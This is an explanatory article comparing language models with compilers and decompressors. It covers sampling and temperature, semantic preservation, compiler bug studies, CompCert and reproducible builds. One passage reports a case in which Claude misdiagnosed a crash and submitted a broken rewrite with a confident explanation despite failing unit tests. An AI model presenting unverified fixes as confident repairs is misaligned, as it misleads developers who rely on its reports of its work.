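# Language Models Compared with Compilers and Decompressors: Repeatability, Correctness and When Output Can Go Unread

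## What it means to call a language model a compiler or a decompressor

A compiler translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into instructions that a processor can carry out. A decompressor rebuilds a large file from a small one. A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is, and software around it uses those likelihoods to write answers, essays and computer programs. All three usually turn a short input into a longer output.

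Programmers rarely read what a compiler produces, and nobody proofreads a file after unzipping it. Since 2023, some programmers and researchers have argued that code from language models will also become an intermediate product that people use without reading. Others think the comparison is bad, but disagree about why.

Here is a complete function in the programming language C, which takes a whole number and returns the next one:

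`int increment(int n) { return n + 1; }`

On an ordinary PC, the GCC compiler turns that line into about seven machine instructions with optimisation off, and into two with it on. The two outputs look very different but do the same thing, which anyone can check against the published C standard, where the meaning of `n + 1` is defined.

The simplest kind of decompressor reverses run-length coding, which stores each run of a repeated letter as a count and the letter. Given `12a3b`, it writes `aaaaaaaaaaaabbb`. No other output is correct, because a decompressor of this kind must restore the original exactly.

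Given the prompt "Write a C function that adds one to a number", a language model may well reply with the line above. It may also reply with a function for decimal numbers, one that changes the number in place, or one that prevents the result from exceeding the largest value an `int` can hold. These are all fair answers, but they behave differently.

### From prompt to text

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows how a model assigns probabilities to the next token, using a toy vocabulary of four words and the prompt "So long and thanks for". The network computes a score, or logit, for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax formula then turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score,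 giving 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, then divides each result by their sum, 7.49. "All" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

The software then picks one token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that "the" comes up about a third of the time. It adds that token to the prompt, the network computes new scores for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end. Every later score depends on the tokens already chosen, so one different draw near the start can change the rest of the text.

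Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. The software divides every score by the temperature τ before it applies softmax, so that token i, with score uᵢ, has the probability

p(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the scores and favours the leader. A temperature above 1 flattens them. For the same four words, Jurafsky and Martin give these values:

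| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Sampling at temperature zero would require dividing by zero, so by convention the software skips the random draw and always takes the most probable token. Jurafsky and Martin call this greedy decoding. In principle it is deterministic, since the same model with the same context always yields the same string, but the text tends to be generic and repetitive.

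Commercial services fall a little short of the principle. Anthropic's reference entry for the temperature setting warns that results at 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic" (the arithmetic on a shared server can vary slightly). Many users also cannot follow a common reply in this debate, "Just set the temperature to zero", because several recent models do not let them choose the setting. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, notes that the setting has no effect on Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that version 1.0 of the company's Python library removed the parameter on 20 August 2026. OpenAI's reasoning models generally do not accept such settings either, according to a table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on the company's developer forum.

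### Five properties that the comparison runs together

Reliability is at least five separate properties, and an expander can have some of them without the others. People who call compilers reliable and models unreliable, or who expect models to catch up, tend to treat it as a single property.

Repeatability means that the same input always gives the same output, whether or not that output is correct. A calculator that answers 5 whenever someone types 2 + 2 is repeatable but wrong.

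An input has a fixed meaning when a rule or document outside the tool determines what the tool should do with it. The Java Language Specification does this for Java programs, and Isaac Van Doren's *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, a blog post online by May 2026, emphasizes that the specification is 892 pages long. The definition of a compressed file's format does the same for the file. An English prompt has no such rule or document, and most prompts are underspecified, meaning that several programs with different behaviour would satisfy them.

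A correctness guarantee gives people grounds to trust an output before they look at it. For a compiler, the guarantee is semantic preservation, which means that the compiled program behaves only in ways that the source program allows. The source program must have a fixed meaning, because otherwise there is nothing definite for the compiled program to match. Real compilers have bugs, so for most of them the guarantee is a well-founded expectation rather than a proof.

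Compilers and language models can also be compared by how much a small change in the input changes the output. A C programmer can add a comment or consistently rename a variable without changing how the program behaves. Changing `<` to `<=` does change the behaviour, but the programmer can use the C standard to predict how. English has no such rules for predicting how a change in wording will affect the program a model writes. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026), a study of models that write code, presents one scheduling problem in two wordings, and the model reasons differently about each and produces code with a different structure. This result is only suggestive, because GCC's two versions of `increment` also differ in structure, and someone would have to run both programs to show a difference that matters.

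Robust pass@k measures how well a model performs when its prompts are changed slightly. Ordinary pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The robust version, as *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) explains, takes the worst result over a set of randomly altered prompts. It is hard to define a small change in English. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) describes a method that makes paraphrases by swapping words for others of similar meaning. The method then has to rank the paraphrases by similarity to the original, because the settings that control the swapping do not show how much the meaning has changed.

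The fifth property is easy checking, meaning that someone can find out whether an output is right with much less effort than reading it all would take. The means of deciding is called an oracle. A ZIP file carries a checksum, a short number computed from the original, and the unzipping software checks the result against it almost instantly. For a large program the usual oracle is a suite of tests, which covers only what somebody thought to test. Software engineers increasingly see checking as the scarce resource. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, relays the findings of an industry retreat on the future of software development, the first of which is that checking code has replaced writing it as the bottleneck.

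Compilers and decompressors do not have the same five properties. Changing one character of the run-length code `12a3b` to make `92a3b` increases the output from 15 letters to 95. Small changes to the input often alter a decompressor's output as badly as they alter any language model's, but this does no harm because people do not edit compressed files by hand.

The decompressor comparison also has two versions, with different requirements. In the loose version, someone asks a chatbot to compress a text into a few symbols and later asks it to restore the text from them. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, reports that a chatbot restored the chorus of a Rick Astley song word for word every time, but not the complete lyrics. *Compression with LLMs* tests GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way on excerpts from short stories, and scores exact recovery of the text separately from recovery of its meaning.

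The strict version uses the model's probabilities in an ordinary compression program. *Meet LLMc* (University of Washington, 2025) describes a program that stores each token's rank in the model's list of likely continuations. In the four-word example, "the" would be stored as 2. To decompress, the program runs the same model on the same context and looks up the second entry. If the list is in a different order on the second run, the program produces the wrong word, so strict decompression requires repeatability. The disputes about compilers are largely about whether compiling requires it too.

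### The case for the comparison

On 24 January 2023 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had helped found OpenAI, posted a sentence that much of the later debate quotes: "The hottest new programming language is English". The post was a quip and gave no argument, but Karpathy expanded on the idea in a June 2025 talk. *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a recording of the talk, describes prompts as programs that people write in English and proposes the name Software 3.0 for this way of working. The model here is less like a compiler than an interpreter, a program that carries out source code directly without first translating it. Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, records Karpathy's advice in the talk to keep the model on a tight leash and make human checking fast, and a remark that a demonstration has to work once while a product has to work every time.

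In *Large Language Models*, Marcondes, Almeida and Novais (2023) argue that language models might replace programming languages such as C by translating from English. Those languages had replaced assembly language, a readable notation for machine instructions, for most purposes, and assembly had replaced punched cards. The paper uses a textbook definition of a compiler as something that converts sentences of a source language into sentences of a target language. It also notes that the transformer, the type of network behind today's models, was first built to translate between human languages. An ordinary compiler is then a deterministic translator and a language model a probabilistic one. Under their proposal, programmers would edit the generated code no more than they now edit a compiler's assembly output. If the program didn't work correctly, they would fix the prompt.

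Marcondes and colleagues call their paper speculative, and their one experiment is small. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 an introductory exercise about five soldiers who fetch cookies for a queen, in which the task is to find the soldier who brought the most. On the first run, the output was a request for missing details. On the second, with the same prompt, the model filled in the details itself and produced a Python program. The researchers attribute the variation to weight matrices inside the network, but this cannot be right because the weights stay fixed once training ends. The usual cause is the random sampling of tokens. When the researchers restated the exercise in set notation, the code was not clearly better or more readable. They take this as a sign that clarifying questions can partly replace formal notation, which is an interesting idea, but a single exercise is little evidence for it.

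To deal with errors, the paper suggests returning error messages and failed tests to the model, or generating several programs and keeping the best. To deal with variation in the output, it suggests holding the model's internal state constant, but leaves the details to future work.

Vivek Haldar, a programmer who blogs about software, reaches the same conclusion from experience in *LLMs are compilers*, an undated post that cites material from February 2023. Haldar reports a study in which Copilot, an early coding assistant, solved half of a set of first-year programming problems on the first try and 60% of the rest after changes to the wording alone, or 80% in all. When the output was wrong, programmers tended to adjust the prompt or start again instead of debugging the generated code, which is roughly how people treat a compiler's output. Haldar expects models to eventually become as reliable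 as compilers.

The argument assumes that programmers stopped reading assembly because compilers became reliable, and that language models will become reliable in the same sense. Error rates have fallen a long way since 2023, which supports the forecast about models but does not settle it. Measuring an error rate requires agreement about what the right output was, and for many prompts there is no such agreement.

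### The objection from non-determinism

Birgitta Böckeler, a software engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, has opposed the comparison since at least 2023. In *How is GenAI different from other code generators?* (2023), Böckeler denies that models are another level of abstraction. They help people work at every existing level, from low-level code to ready-made business platforms, and each level still limits how much control people have. In *I still care about the code* (2025), Böckeler calls models "inferrers", whereas a compiler turns structured input into repeatable, predictable output. Engineers might constrain a model until it nearly always gives the same output for the same input, but the input might then no longer be free-form English, and the model would lose much of its value.

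Martin Fowler, on whose website Böckeler writes, gives an example from Fortran, one of the oldest programming languages. In a passage quoted in duncan.dev's *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*, he recalls compiling a function a hundred times and finding that "the result still manifested the exact same bugs". A prompt stored with a project's files does not guarantee the same result each time. Fowler's example is well chosen because it keeps repeatability separate from correctness. The programmer wrote the bugs, and the compiler reproduces them consistently enough for someone to find them.

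Loukides (2024), in *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, turns this into an argument about maintenance. Loukides holds that every stage of programming needs what the programmer Kevlin Henney calls a "repository of determinism", a text that settles what the software does. Assembly once filled that role, and source code fills it now. A prompt cannot fill it, even at temperature zero, because that setting helps only while the prompt and the model both stay the same. Programmers improve a program by changing the prompt, and companies replace their models on their own schedule. The objection is about the effects of small changes, so it would apply even to a perfectly repeatable model. It could be tested by making one modest edit to a prompt, regenerating the whole program, and counting how many unrelated behaviours changed.

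The security company Trail of Bits published the most detailed version, *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, on 19 December 2025. The article names determinism as the missing property, but most of its argument concerns semantic preservation. Its main example is the `increment` function above, which its author asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate into Python. All three returned the same function, which returns `n + 1`, and did not mention that the two languages handle large numbers differently. Python integers can grow without limit. A C `int` has a largest value, commonly 2,147,483,647, and the C standard permits any result if a program adds one to it.

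The example proves less than the article concludes from it. Three models from three companies gave the same answer, so variation between runs did not cause the problem. The translation is even defensible by a compiler writer's standard, because the Python version returns the same result wherever C defines one, and where C permits any result, a larger number is permitted too. But the translation may lose what the original programmer intended. The programmer might have relied on a particular compiler that wraps round to a negative number at the limit, and nothing in the source code would show it. Trail of Bits itself makes this point, which is about information missing from the input.

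In the article's other case, which comes from real work, a developer ran Vendetect, the company's tool for detecting copied code, and it crashed. Claude blamed a function that calls itself repeatedly, rewrote it and submitted the repair with a confident explanation. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any output. The actual cause of the crash was two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which macOS does not distinguish by default. The unit tests failed on the new code, so there was an easy way to catch the mistake. The article recommends treating a model's output like the work of a junior developer on their first day, at least until engineers have tools that can prove a change preserves behaviour.

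### The objection from missing meaning

Van Doren agrees with the critics that models are not compilers, but thinks randomness is the wrong reason. A compiler that chose at random which of the processor's registers (its small internal storage slots) would hold each value would produce a different file on nearly every run, yet every file would do what the source code specifies. A model, in turn, can be made deterministic. Van Doren asked a small Llama model for a one-sentence story about a broken robot. With the temperature at zero, or with a fixed seed for the random numbers, the sentence was identical on both runs; without either, it changed. Van Doren argues that a programmer who switched to such a deterministic model would still meet all the usual errors.

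The conclusion is that "programming languages have semantics; prompts don't", where semantics means a defined behaviour for every valid input. If a Java program's behaviour departs from the language specification, someone can find and fix a fault in the tools, but there may be no such fault when a model writes a program its user did not want.

The random compiler is a persuasive example and close to real practice, since the output of many compilers varies slightly from run to run. The deterministic model is weaker evidence, because a story about a robot has no right answer and Van Doren does not test the prediction about coding errors. One could easily test it by running the same programming tasks with and without a fixed seed and comparing the number of wrong programs. The two reversals also don't justify Van Doren's claim that determinism is "completely irrelevant", because someone debugging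 a program still needs it to stay the same while they look for the bug.

Better models would not remove this objection. Even if a model always produced a program that fitted the request, the user would still be leaving it to choose how to store the data, what to do with bad input and how much security to provide. Trail of Bits gives the example of "add error handling to this function", which could mean catching exceptions, validating inputs, returning error codes or writing to a log. A compiler makes choices too, but the language definition confines them to matters the programmer has agreed not to care about. One can measure how much the gaps in a request matter in practice by generating many programs from it, running them on the same inputs and counting how often their outputs differ.

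The remedy might be to give prompts a defined meaning. Van Doren doubts this would be worth the trouble, because the prompt would start to look like a programming language and an outside checker would have to confirm every output. The result would resemble a slow, expensive compiler that sometimes fails. *Djinnlang* (2026) describes a working system of roughly this kind. The programmer writes only a specification, a precise statement of what each function must do, and the system requires a proof that the specification is unambiguous. A language model then writes the code and the proofs, and nobody has to read the code. *Djinnlang* reports that models can do this, "albeit currently at high cost", and that the distinction between specifying and programming almost disappears. Both findings fit Van Doren's expectations about cost and the loss of free-form English.

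The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra raised this worry long before language models, in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, an essay published in 1979. He argued that formal notation makes programming possible, because a few simple rules of manipulation exclude kinds of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in ordinary speech. Supporters of programming in English had assumed that notation was a burden a cleverer machine could remove. According to the essay, Greek mathematics stalled because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and European mathematics advanced rapidly once it had symbols. Dijkstra also argued that changing the interface between people and machines can add work for both, and that if computers had only ever understood English, people would have had to spend their time building a formal language out of it.

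Dijkstra ended his essay by saying he suspected that machines programmed in natural language would be as hard to build as to use. Engineers have now built them, but people still dispute whether they are hard to use well, and the essay's historical sketch cannot settle the question. A fair test would give comparable programmers the same task, have some write formal specifications and others talk to a model in English, and count the wrong programs each group accepted. The second group should be free to answer the model's clarifying questions, a possibility Dijkstra's argument did not consider.

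### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, also undated, Haldar dismissed that complaint as "not even wrong". Haldar argued that the comparison with compilers was always about a step up in abstraction, and that models need not share every trait of compilers. Engineers routinely build dependable systems from undependable components. Programs already rely on caches that hit or miss, threads that run in no fixed order, and memory managers that interrupt at unpredictable times. Haldar would manage models in the same way, with clear specifications, tests, and feedback from software and people. This approach suits programming especially well because anyone can run the code and compare the result with what they intended.

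The examples support the principle better than they support its application to generated code. A cache miss slows a program without changing its answer. Threads can change an answer, but programmers treat that as a bug. In each case, engineers know which results must stay fixed and have a mechanism that keeps them fixed. For generated code, that mechanism is the test suite or some other oracle, so the strength of Haldar's argument depends on how good the oracle is. The relevant measure is the share of programs that pass every available check but still do something their users would reject.

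Before relying on generated code, Böckeler weighs how much damage an error would do, how likely one is, and how likely someone would be to catch it. As a practical test, Böckeler suggests asking at what point an engineer on call that night would agree to release a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines. Haldar's methods mainly address the chance of an error and the likelihood of catching it, so the two ask for much the same information and are closer than their slogans suggest.

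Redundancy also depends on the parts failing independently. Three such components that each fail one time in a hundred will all fail together about once in a million. But models learn from overlapping text and may have the same weaknesses. In the Trail of Bits translation, all three models gave the same Python function and none mentioned overflow, so a vote among them would not have revealed the problem.

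## C compilers and why their output goes unread

C compilers are a useful test case for when output can go unread because computer scientists have defined what a correct compiler does and measured how often real ones fail.

### What a correct compiler guarantees

Let P be a source program, T the machine-code program that a compiler makes from it, and Beh(X) the set of all behaviours that a program X can have. Semantic preservation is then the condition

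Beh(T) ⊆ Beh(P), provided that P has no undefined behaviour

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the left set is also in the right set. "Behaviour" covers what someone can observe from outside, such as the text a program prints, the data it reads and whether it finishes. It does not cover speed or memory use, so a compiler can improve both.

The condition requires only a subset because C leaves some choices to the compiler. In the expression `add(left(), right())`, the C standard does not specify whether `left` or `right` runs first. If each function prints its own name, the source allows two printouts, and a compiled program that always produces the same one is correct. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) counts 52 kinds of such "unspecified" behaviour in the 1999 version of the standard.

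Undefined behaviour is more drastic, because the standard places no requirement at all on a program that triggers it. Yang and colleagues count 191 kinds. The overflow in `increment` is one of them, and its effect is easier to see in a function that asks whether adding one to a number makes it larger:

`int grows(int x) { return x + 1 > x; }`

For x = 5, the function checks whether 6 is greater than 5 and returns 1, which means true in C. It also returns 1 for every other number below the usual `int` maximum of 2,147,483,647. At the maximum, x + 1 does not fit into an `int`, and the C standard does not define what the call does. One compiler may replace the whole body with `return 1`, since that is the answer in every case the standard defines. Another may emit an addition and a comparison. The processor's addition then wraps round to −2,147,483,648, which is smaller than x, so the function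 returns 0, or false. The two compiled programs give different results even though both compilers are correct.

The disagreement can even occur inside one program. In 2011, Yang and colleagues noted that current versions of GCC, Intel's compiler and LLVM (the compiler framework behind the C compiler Clang) all evaluated `(x+1)>x` as 1 while also evaluating the largest signed integer plus one as the most negative integer. They also cite a case from Native Client, Google's software for running untrusted code safely, in which a routine cleanup of the C code introduced an undefined operation that allowed the compiler to remove a security check.

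Unlike the gaps in an English prompt, C's gaps are on a published list, so programmers can learn to avoid them and can run tools that detect many of them. The guarantee that lets C programmers ignore machine code holds only if they avoid these gaps.

### How often compilers fail

Compilers sometimes break the guarantee even for programs that meet the condition. Programmers call this a miscompilation, and it often happens without warning. Yang and colleagues spent three years looking for miscompilations with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. A script compiles the program with several compilers, or with one compiler at several optimisation settings, then runs each compiled version and compares the checksums. If they differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and a majority vote suggests which.

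The comparison works only if each program has exactly one correct output. Much of Csmith's 40,000-line code therefore keeps undefined and unspecified behaviour out of the programs it writes. For instance, it puts arithmetic that might overflow inside protective functions and tracks what each pointer could refer to. Because the C standard guarantees that each of these programs has one correct checksum, the researchers could make the comparison without working out what it was.

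By 2011 the team had reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release until someone fixes the bug. Every compiler in the study crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others, and the five commercial ones did both within a few hours of testing. In one example, the version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 miscompiled a function that only tests whether 1 is greater than 255. The compiled function returned true at every optimisation level. Ubuntu's packagers had heavily modified this version, and the original GCC did not have the bug. Turning optimisation off is a common precaution, but the team found 4 GCC bugs and 19 LLVM bugs that appeared even with it off.

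Yang and colleagues also measured error rates by running a million random programs through 11 versions of GCC and 10 of LLVM. GCC produced wrong code in at most 0.043% of cases, and the newest version tested, 4.5.0, did so in 0.0054%, or 54 in a million. LLVM's rate fell from 7.5% in version 2.4 to 0.0002%, or two in a million, in version 2.8.

The last figure probably makes LLVM look more reliable than it was, because its developers had been fixing bugs that Csmith itself exposed. Csmith also left out strings, floating-point numbers, recursion and several other common features of C. On the other hand, its random programs combine features in ways that people rarely do, so they are more likely to expose compiler bugs than ordinary code is. The numbers are more useful for comparing versions than for predicting how often a programmer will encounter a miscompilation.

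The team never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They suggest this is because most compiler bugs are in the optimising stages, which work on an internal form of the program that differs greatly between compilers. A vote among compilers is therefore more informative than one among the three language models that translated `increment`.

Compilers still have bugs. In *Proving the Wrong Program*, Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026) counted at least 124 miscompilations that LLVM's developers fixed between July 2024 and September 2026, or roughly one a week. They counted only bugs that could plausibly affect programs in Rust, whose compiler relies on LLVM, so the total is probably higher. Some bugs also survive for many years. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (2025) describes a testing tool, LegoFuzz, that exposed a GCC miscompilation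 dating to a code change from 2006 or earlier.

Such bugs rarely affect existing programs, however. For each of dozens of known bugs, Tan and colleagues compiled 13 Rust programs from 10 popular projects with the compiler before and after the bug was fixed. Of the 552 pairs that compiled, 447 were identical byte for byte, so the bug had no effect on them. Another 9 pairs differed only in the layout of the file. The researchers ran the remaining 96 pairs on the same inputs and saw no difference in output. Thirteen programs is a small sample, and all of them target an unusual kind of virtual machine that produces mathematical proofs of what it ran. But Tan and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Marcozzi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about how Clang and LLVM bugs affect the packages of Debian, a large free operating system.

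The likely reason is that the surviving bugs are ones that ordinary code doesn't trigger. If a bug broke common programs, thousands of people would run into it within days of a release. Programmers who do unusual things are more likely to hit the bugs that remain. According to the 2011 website of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, compilers caused most of the problems people had compiling it. More recently, *Understanding Typing-Related Bugs in Solidity Compiler* (2025) reports that He and Zhong examined 806 changes that 603 GitHub projects had made because of GCC and LLVM bugs. The projects commonly rewrote the affected code or restricted which compiler versions people could use.

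### CompCert, a compiler with a proof

Researchers have been proving compilers correct since 1967, starting with a translator for simple arithmetic. The best-known modern example is CompCert, a compiler for a large part of C that Xavier Leroy of the French research institute INRIA presented in 2009. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert and its proof of semantic preservation, meaning that the compiled code behaves as the source program specifies. Leroy wrote both the compiler and the proof in Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant, which checks every step of a mathematical argument.

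CompCert translates a program through a series of intermediate languages, each with a mathematical definition of what its programs mean. For each translation, a proof shows that the new version P′ of a program has only behaviours that the previous version P allows. The separate results then link up:

Beh(T) ⊆ … ⊆ Beh(P″) ⊆ Beh(P′) ⊆ Beh(P)

The whole theorem has two conditions. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, explain that it applies if CompCert succeeds in compiling the program and the program runs without undefined behaviour. CompCert may therefore refuse a program, or crash, without contradicting the proof. The proof covers every program that meets the conditions, including ones that nobody has written yet, which no amount of testing could do. (A few stages use translation validation instead, in which a proved checker inspects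 each result of an unproved program.)

The theorem also does not cover whether the source program does what its author wanted. If a programmer types `<` instead of `<=`, the code CompCert generates will contain the same mistake.

CompCert's trusted base is everything that must be right for the theorem to hold in practice. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists the logic behind Coq, the software that turns the Coq code into an executable program, and the unproved code that reads the source text at the start and expands certain shorthand instructions at the end. The list also includes the assumptions that the proof's definition of C matches what programmers mean by C and that CompCert's output works with libraries built by other compilers.

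Csmith showed that these limits matter. Yang and colleagues found that version 1.6 of CompCert miscompiled this function:

`int bar(unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }`

The expression `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, and −1 is smaller than both, so the function should return 1. CompCert's version returned 0. This bug and five similar ones were in the unproved part of CompCert that reads the source, and Leroy responded partly by extending the proof to more of that code. Another bug came from CompCert's mathematical description of the PowerPC processor, which did not limit the size of a number that must fit in 16 bits in the real instruction. As a result, CompCert could produce an instruction that doesn't exist, which the assembler, the tool that runs next, rejected.

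The team spent about six years of processor time looking for miscompilations in the version of CompCert then under development and found none. They had found optimisation bugs in every other compiler they tested. The absence of these bugs in CompCert is strong evidence for the proof, because other compilers mostly go wrong in their optimising stages.

Some engineers now rely on CompCert where failures would be very serious. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes control software for nuclear plants that is compiled with CompCert. The software's developers strictly avoid any CompCert extension that lacks a proof.

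Most C programmers still use GCC or Clang, and even verification specialists sometimes do. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether generated C code matches its specification. The tool assumes that Clang compiles this code correctly. Its developers accept that risk because Clang is well tested and their code uses only a simple part of C. Colleagues had tried CompCert, but at the time it did not support many of the processors their users needed. The developers admit that a different compiler version or different settings could in principle change what a program means, and they leave users to make sure that this doesn't happen.

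### The same source, different bytes

Compilers are less repeatable than their reputation. A C compiler, for example, replaces the built-in name `__DATE__` with the date of compilation, so compiling a program that contains it on two different days will normally produce two different files, even if the source hasn't changed.

Most variation comes from the process around the compiler, called the build, which may involve thousands of source files and dozens of tools. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026), a talk by a longtime Debian developer, lists timestamps as the most common cause of differences, followed by build paths, the names of the folders where the build ran. File order can also cause differences. An operating system may list a folder's files in a different order on another machine, and a tool that packs them in the order listed will then produce a different archive.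 If a computer compiles several files at once, they may also finish in a different order each time. A tool that sorts items by their addresses in memory can produce different output too, because those addresses often change between runs.

These differences rarely change what a program does, but they make tampering hard to detect. People can inspect the source code of free software, but almost everyone installs a version that someone else compiled. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, gives the example of SolarWinds, a company whose network-management product carried malicious code to its customers in 2020. The attackers had inserted the code during the build, so someone reading the stored source would not have found it.

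The Reproducible Builds project tries to close this gap. It calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make a bit-for-bit identical copy. If several independent parties rebuild a program and all get the published file, an attacker would have had to compromise all of them in the same way. To make builds reproducible, the project's members remove dates, sort file lists and record which tool versions each build used. They also test for hidden causes of variation. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes disorderfs, a file system that introduces random variation so that builds that depend on file order fail visibly.

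When someone proposed reproducible packages on a Debian mailing list in 2007, many developers thought the idea was impossible (Reproducible Builds, 2024). Ten years later they learned that GCC had been reproducible on several types of computer in the early 1990s. By January 2015, the Debian effort had made more than 80% of packages reproducible, according to *Lots of progress for Debian's reproducible builds* (Edge, 2015).

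On 9 May 2026, Levsen reported that independent rebuilds of forky, the next Debian release, matched 97.2% of the packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs and 98.3% of the packages that work on any processor. These tests recreate Debian's original build conditions as closely as possible. A separate service from Reproducible Builds deliberately varies the conditions, and in mid-2026 it got identical results for 95.4% of forky's source packages on the same type of PC. Another 3.3% gave different results, and most of the rest did not build at all.

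Debian now requires packages to be reproducible, with some exceptions. Its release team announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that it would block new packages that can't be reproduced and existing ones that stop being reproducible. Older packages that never met the standard can stay for now.

A successful rebuild shows that a particular source produced a particular file, but not that the source is good or the compiler correct. Levsen points out that insecure software remains insecure when its build is reproducible. Likewise, everyone who uses the same faulty compiler will reproduce the same miscompilation.

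Builds also become harder to reproduce over time. Reproducible Builds summarises a study by Nanni and colleagues of F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps. The researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had once reproduced exactly. They built 83%, and 94% of those still matched. Most failures happened because other software the app needed was no longer available. This is a milder form of the problem that critics of the compiler comparison raise when they object that companies withdraw old language models.

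### Which properties carry the trust

People left compiled code unread long before most of it was reproducible bit for bit, so repeatability cannot be the main reason they don't read it. In many places compiled code still isn't reproducible. According to Reproducible Builds, a study of 12,180 popular releases on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, found that only 15.4% of one automatic tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of another's matched the published files exactly. Programmers install these packages every day without reading them.

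C's fixed meaning matters much more. Without the C standard, Yang and colleagues could not have called any of the differing checksums wrong, and nobody could have counted LLVM's miscompilations. The standard also determines who must act when a program misbehaves. The programmer must change the source if it breaks the rules; otherwise, the compiler's developers must fix the compiler.

Most programmers use a compiler that has not been proved correct. Outsiders have measured a low error rate, and evidence suggests that the remaining bugs seldom affect ordinary code. Compilers are this reliable largely because many people share them. The same optimising code processes all their programs, even if each program is unique, so one user's bug report can lead to a repair that protects everyone. Companies that make language models also learn from their users' complaints, but they usually cannot trace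 a bad answer to one faulty line and correct it there.

Ease of checking is a smaller reason why compiler output goes unread. A compiled program has no checksum to prove that it matches its source, and reading the machine code would take far longer than reading the C. Programmers test the compiled program, which exercises their own code and the compiler together, but those tests would miss many of the rare cases in which compilers fail. Small changes to the source have predictable effects as long as the program avoids undefined behaviour. Native Client lost a security check when a routine edit introduced undefined behaviour.

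Repeatability is most valuable to people who look for bugs. A compiler developer who receives a report needs to reproduce the failure and then cut the program down to the few lines that cause it, which may take hundreds of attempts. If the failure came and went at random, it would be hard to tell whether removing a line had made the difference. For this purpose the compiler only has to make the same mistake each time, so a changing date in the output file does no harm. Identical bytes allow a stronger check, which let Tan and colleagues rule out any effect of a bug in 447 cases without running the programs.

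## One prompt run a thousand times at temperature zero

Compiled files differ from build to build because of dates, folder names and file order. A language model's output at temperature zero should vary even less, since the software makes no random draw, the weights stay fixed and the network only does arithmetic. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt to one model a thousand times to see whether the output varied.

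*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, describes running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The runs produced 80 different texts, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". After that, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

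Queens is part of New York City, so the two wordings don't contradict each other. The split also explains little of the variety. The eight "New York City" texts can account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so the 992 "Queens" texts must have divided later into at least 72. Texts can diverge at any token, and once they do, the model continues each from a different context.

### Why the order of addition matters

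Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. If a computer kept only three, adding 1,230 and 23.4 would give 1,250 instead of 1,253.4, because the last digits would not fit. How much gets lost depends on the order of the additions. In this example from Thinking Machines Lab, 1e20 means a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

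`(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20` gives 0

`0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)` gives 0.1

On the first line, the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to a vastly larger number. On the second, the two large numbers cancel before the computer adds the 0.1. In a milder test, the researchers took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, shuffled them 10,000 times and added them up after each shuffle. They got 102 different answers, all extremely close to zero.

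A language model's logits come from very long sums, so adding the terms in a different order changes them slightly. At temperature zero, this affects which token is chosen only when the top two scores are almost equal. In the earlier four-word example, "all" scored 1.2 and "the" scored 0.9, so an error of 0.001 would not have changed the choice. If the scores had been 0.9004 and 0.9001, the same error could have given "the" the higher score.

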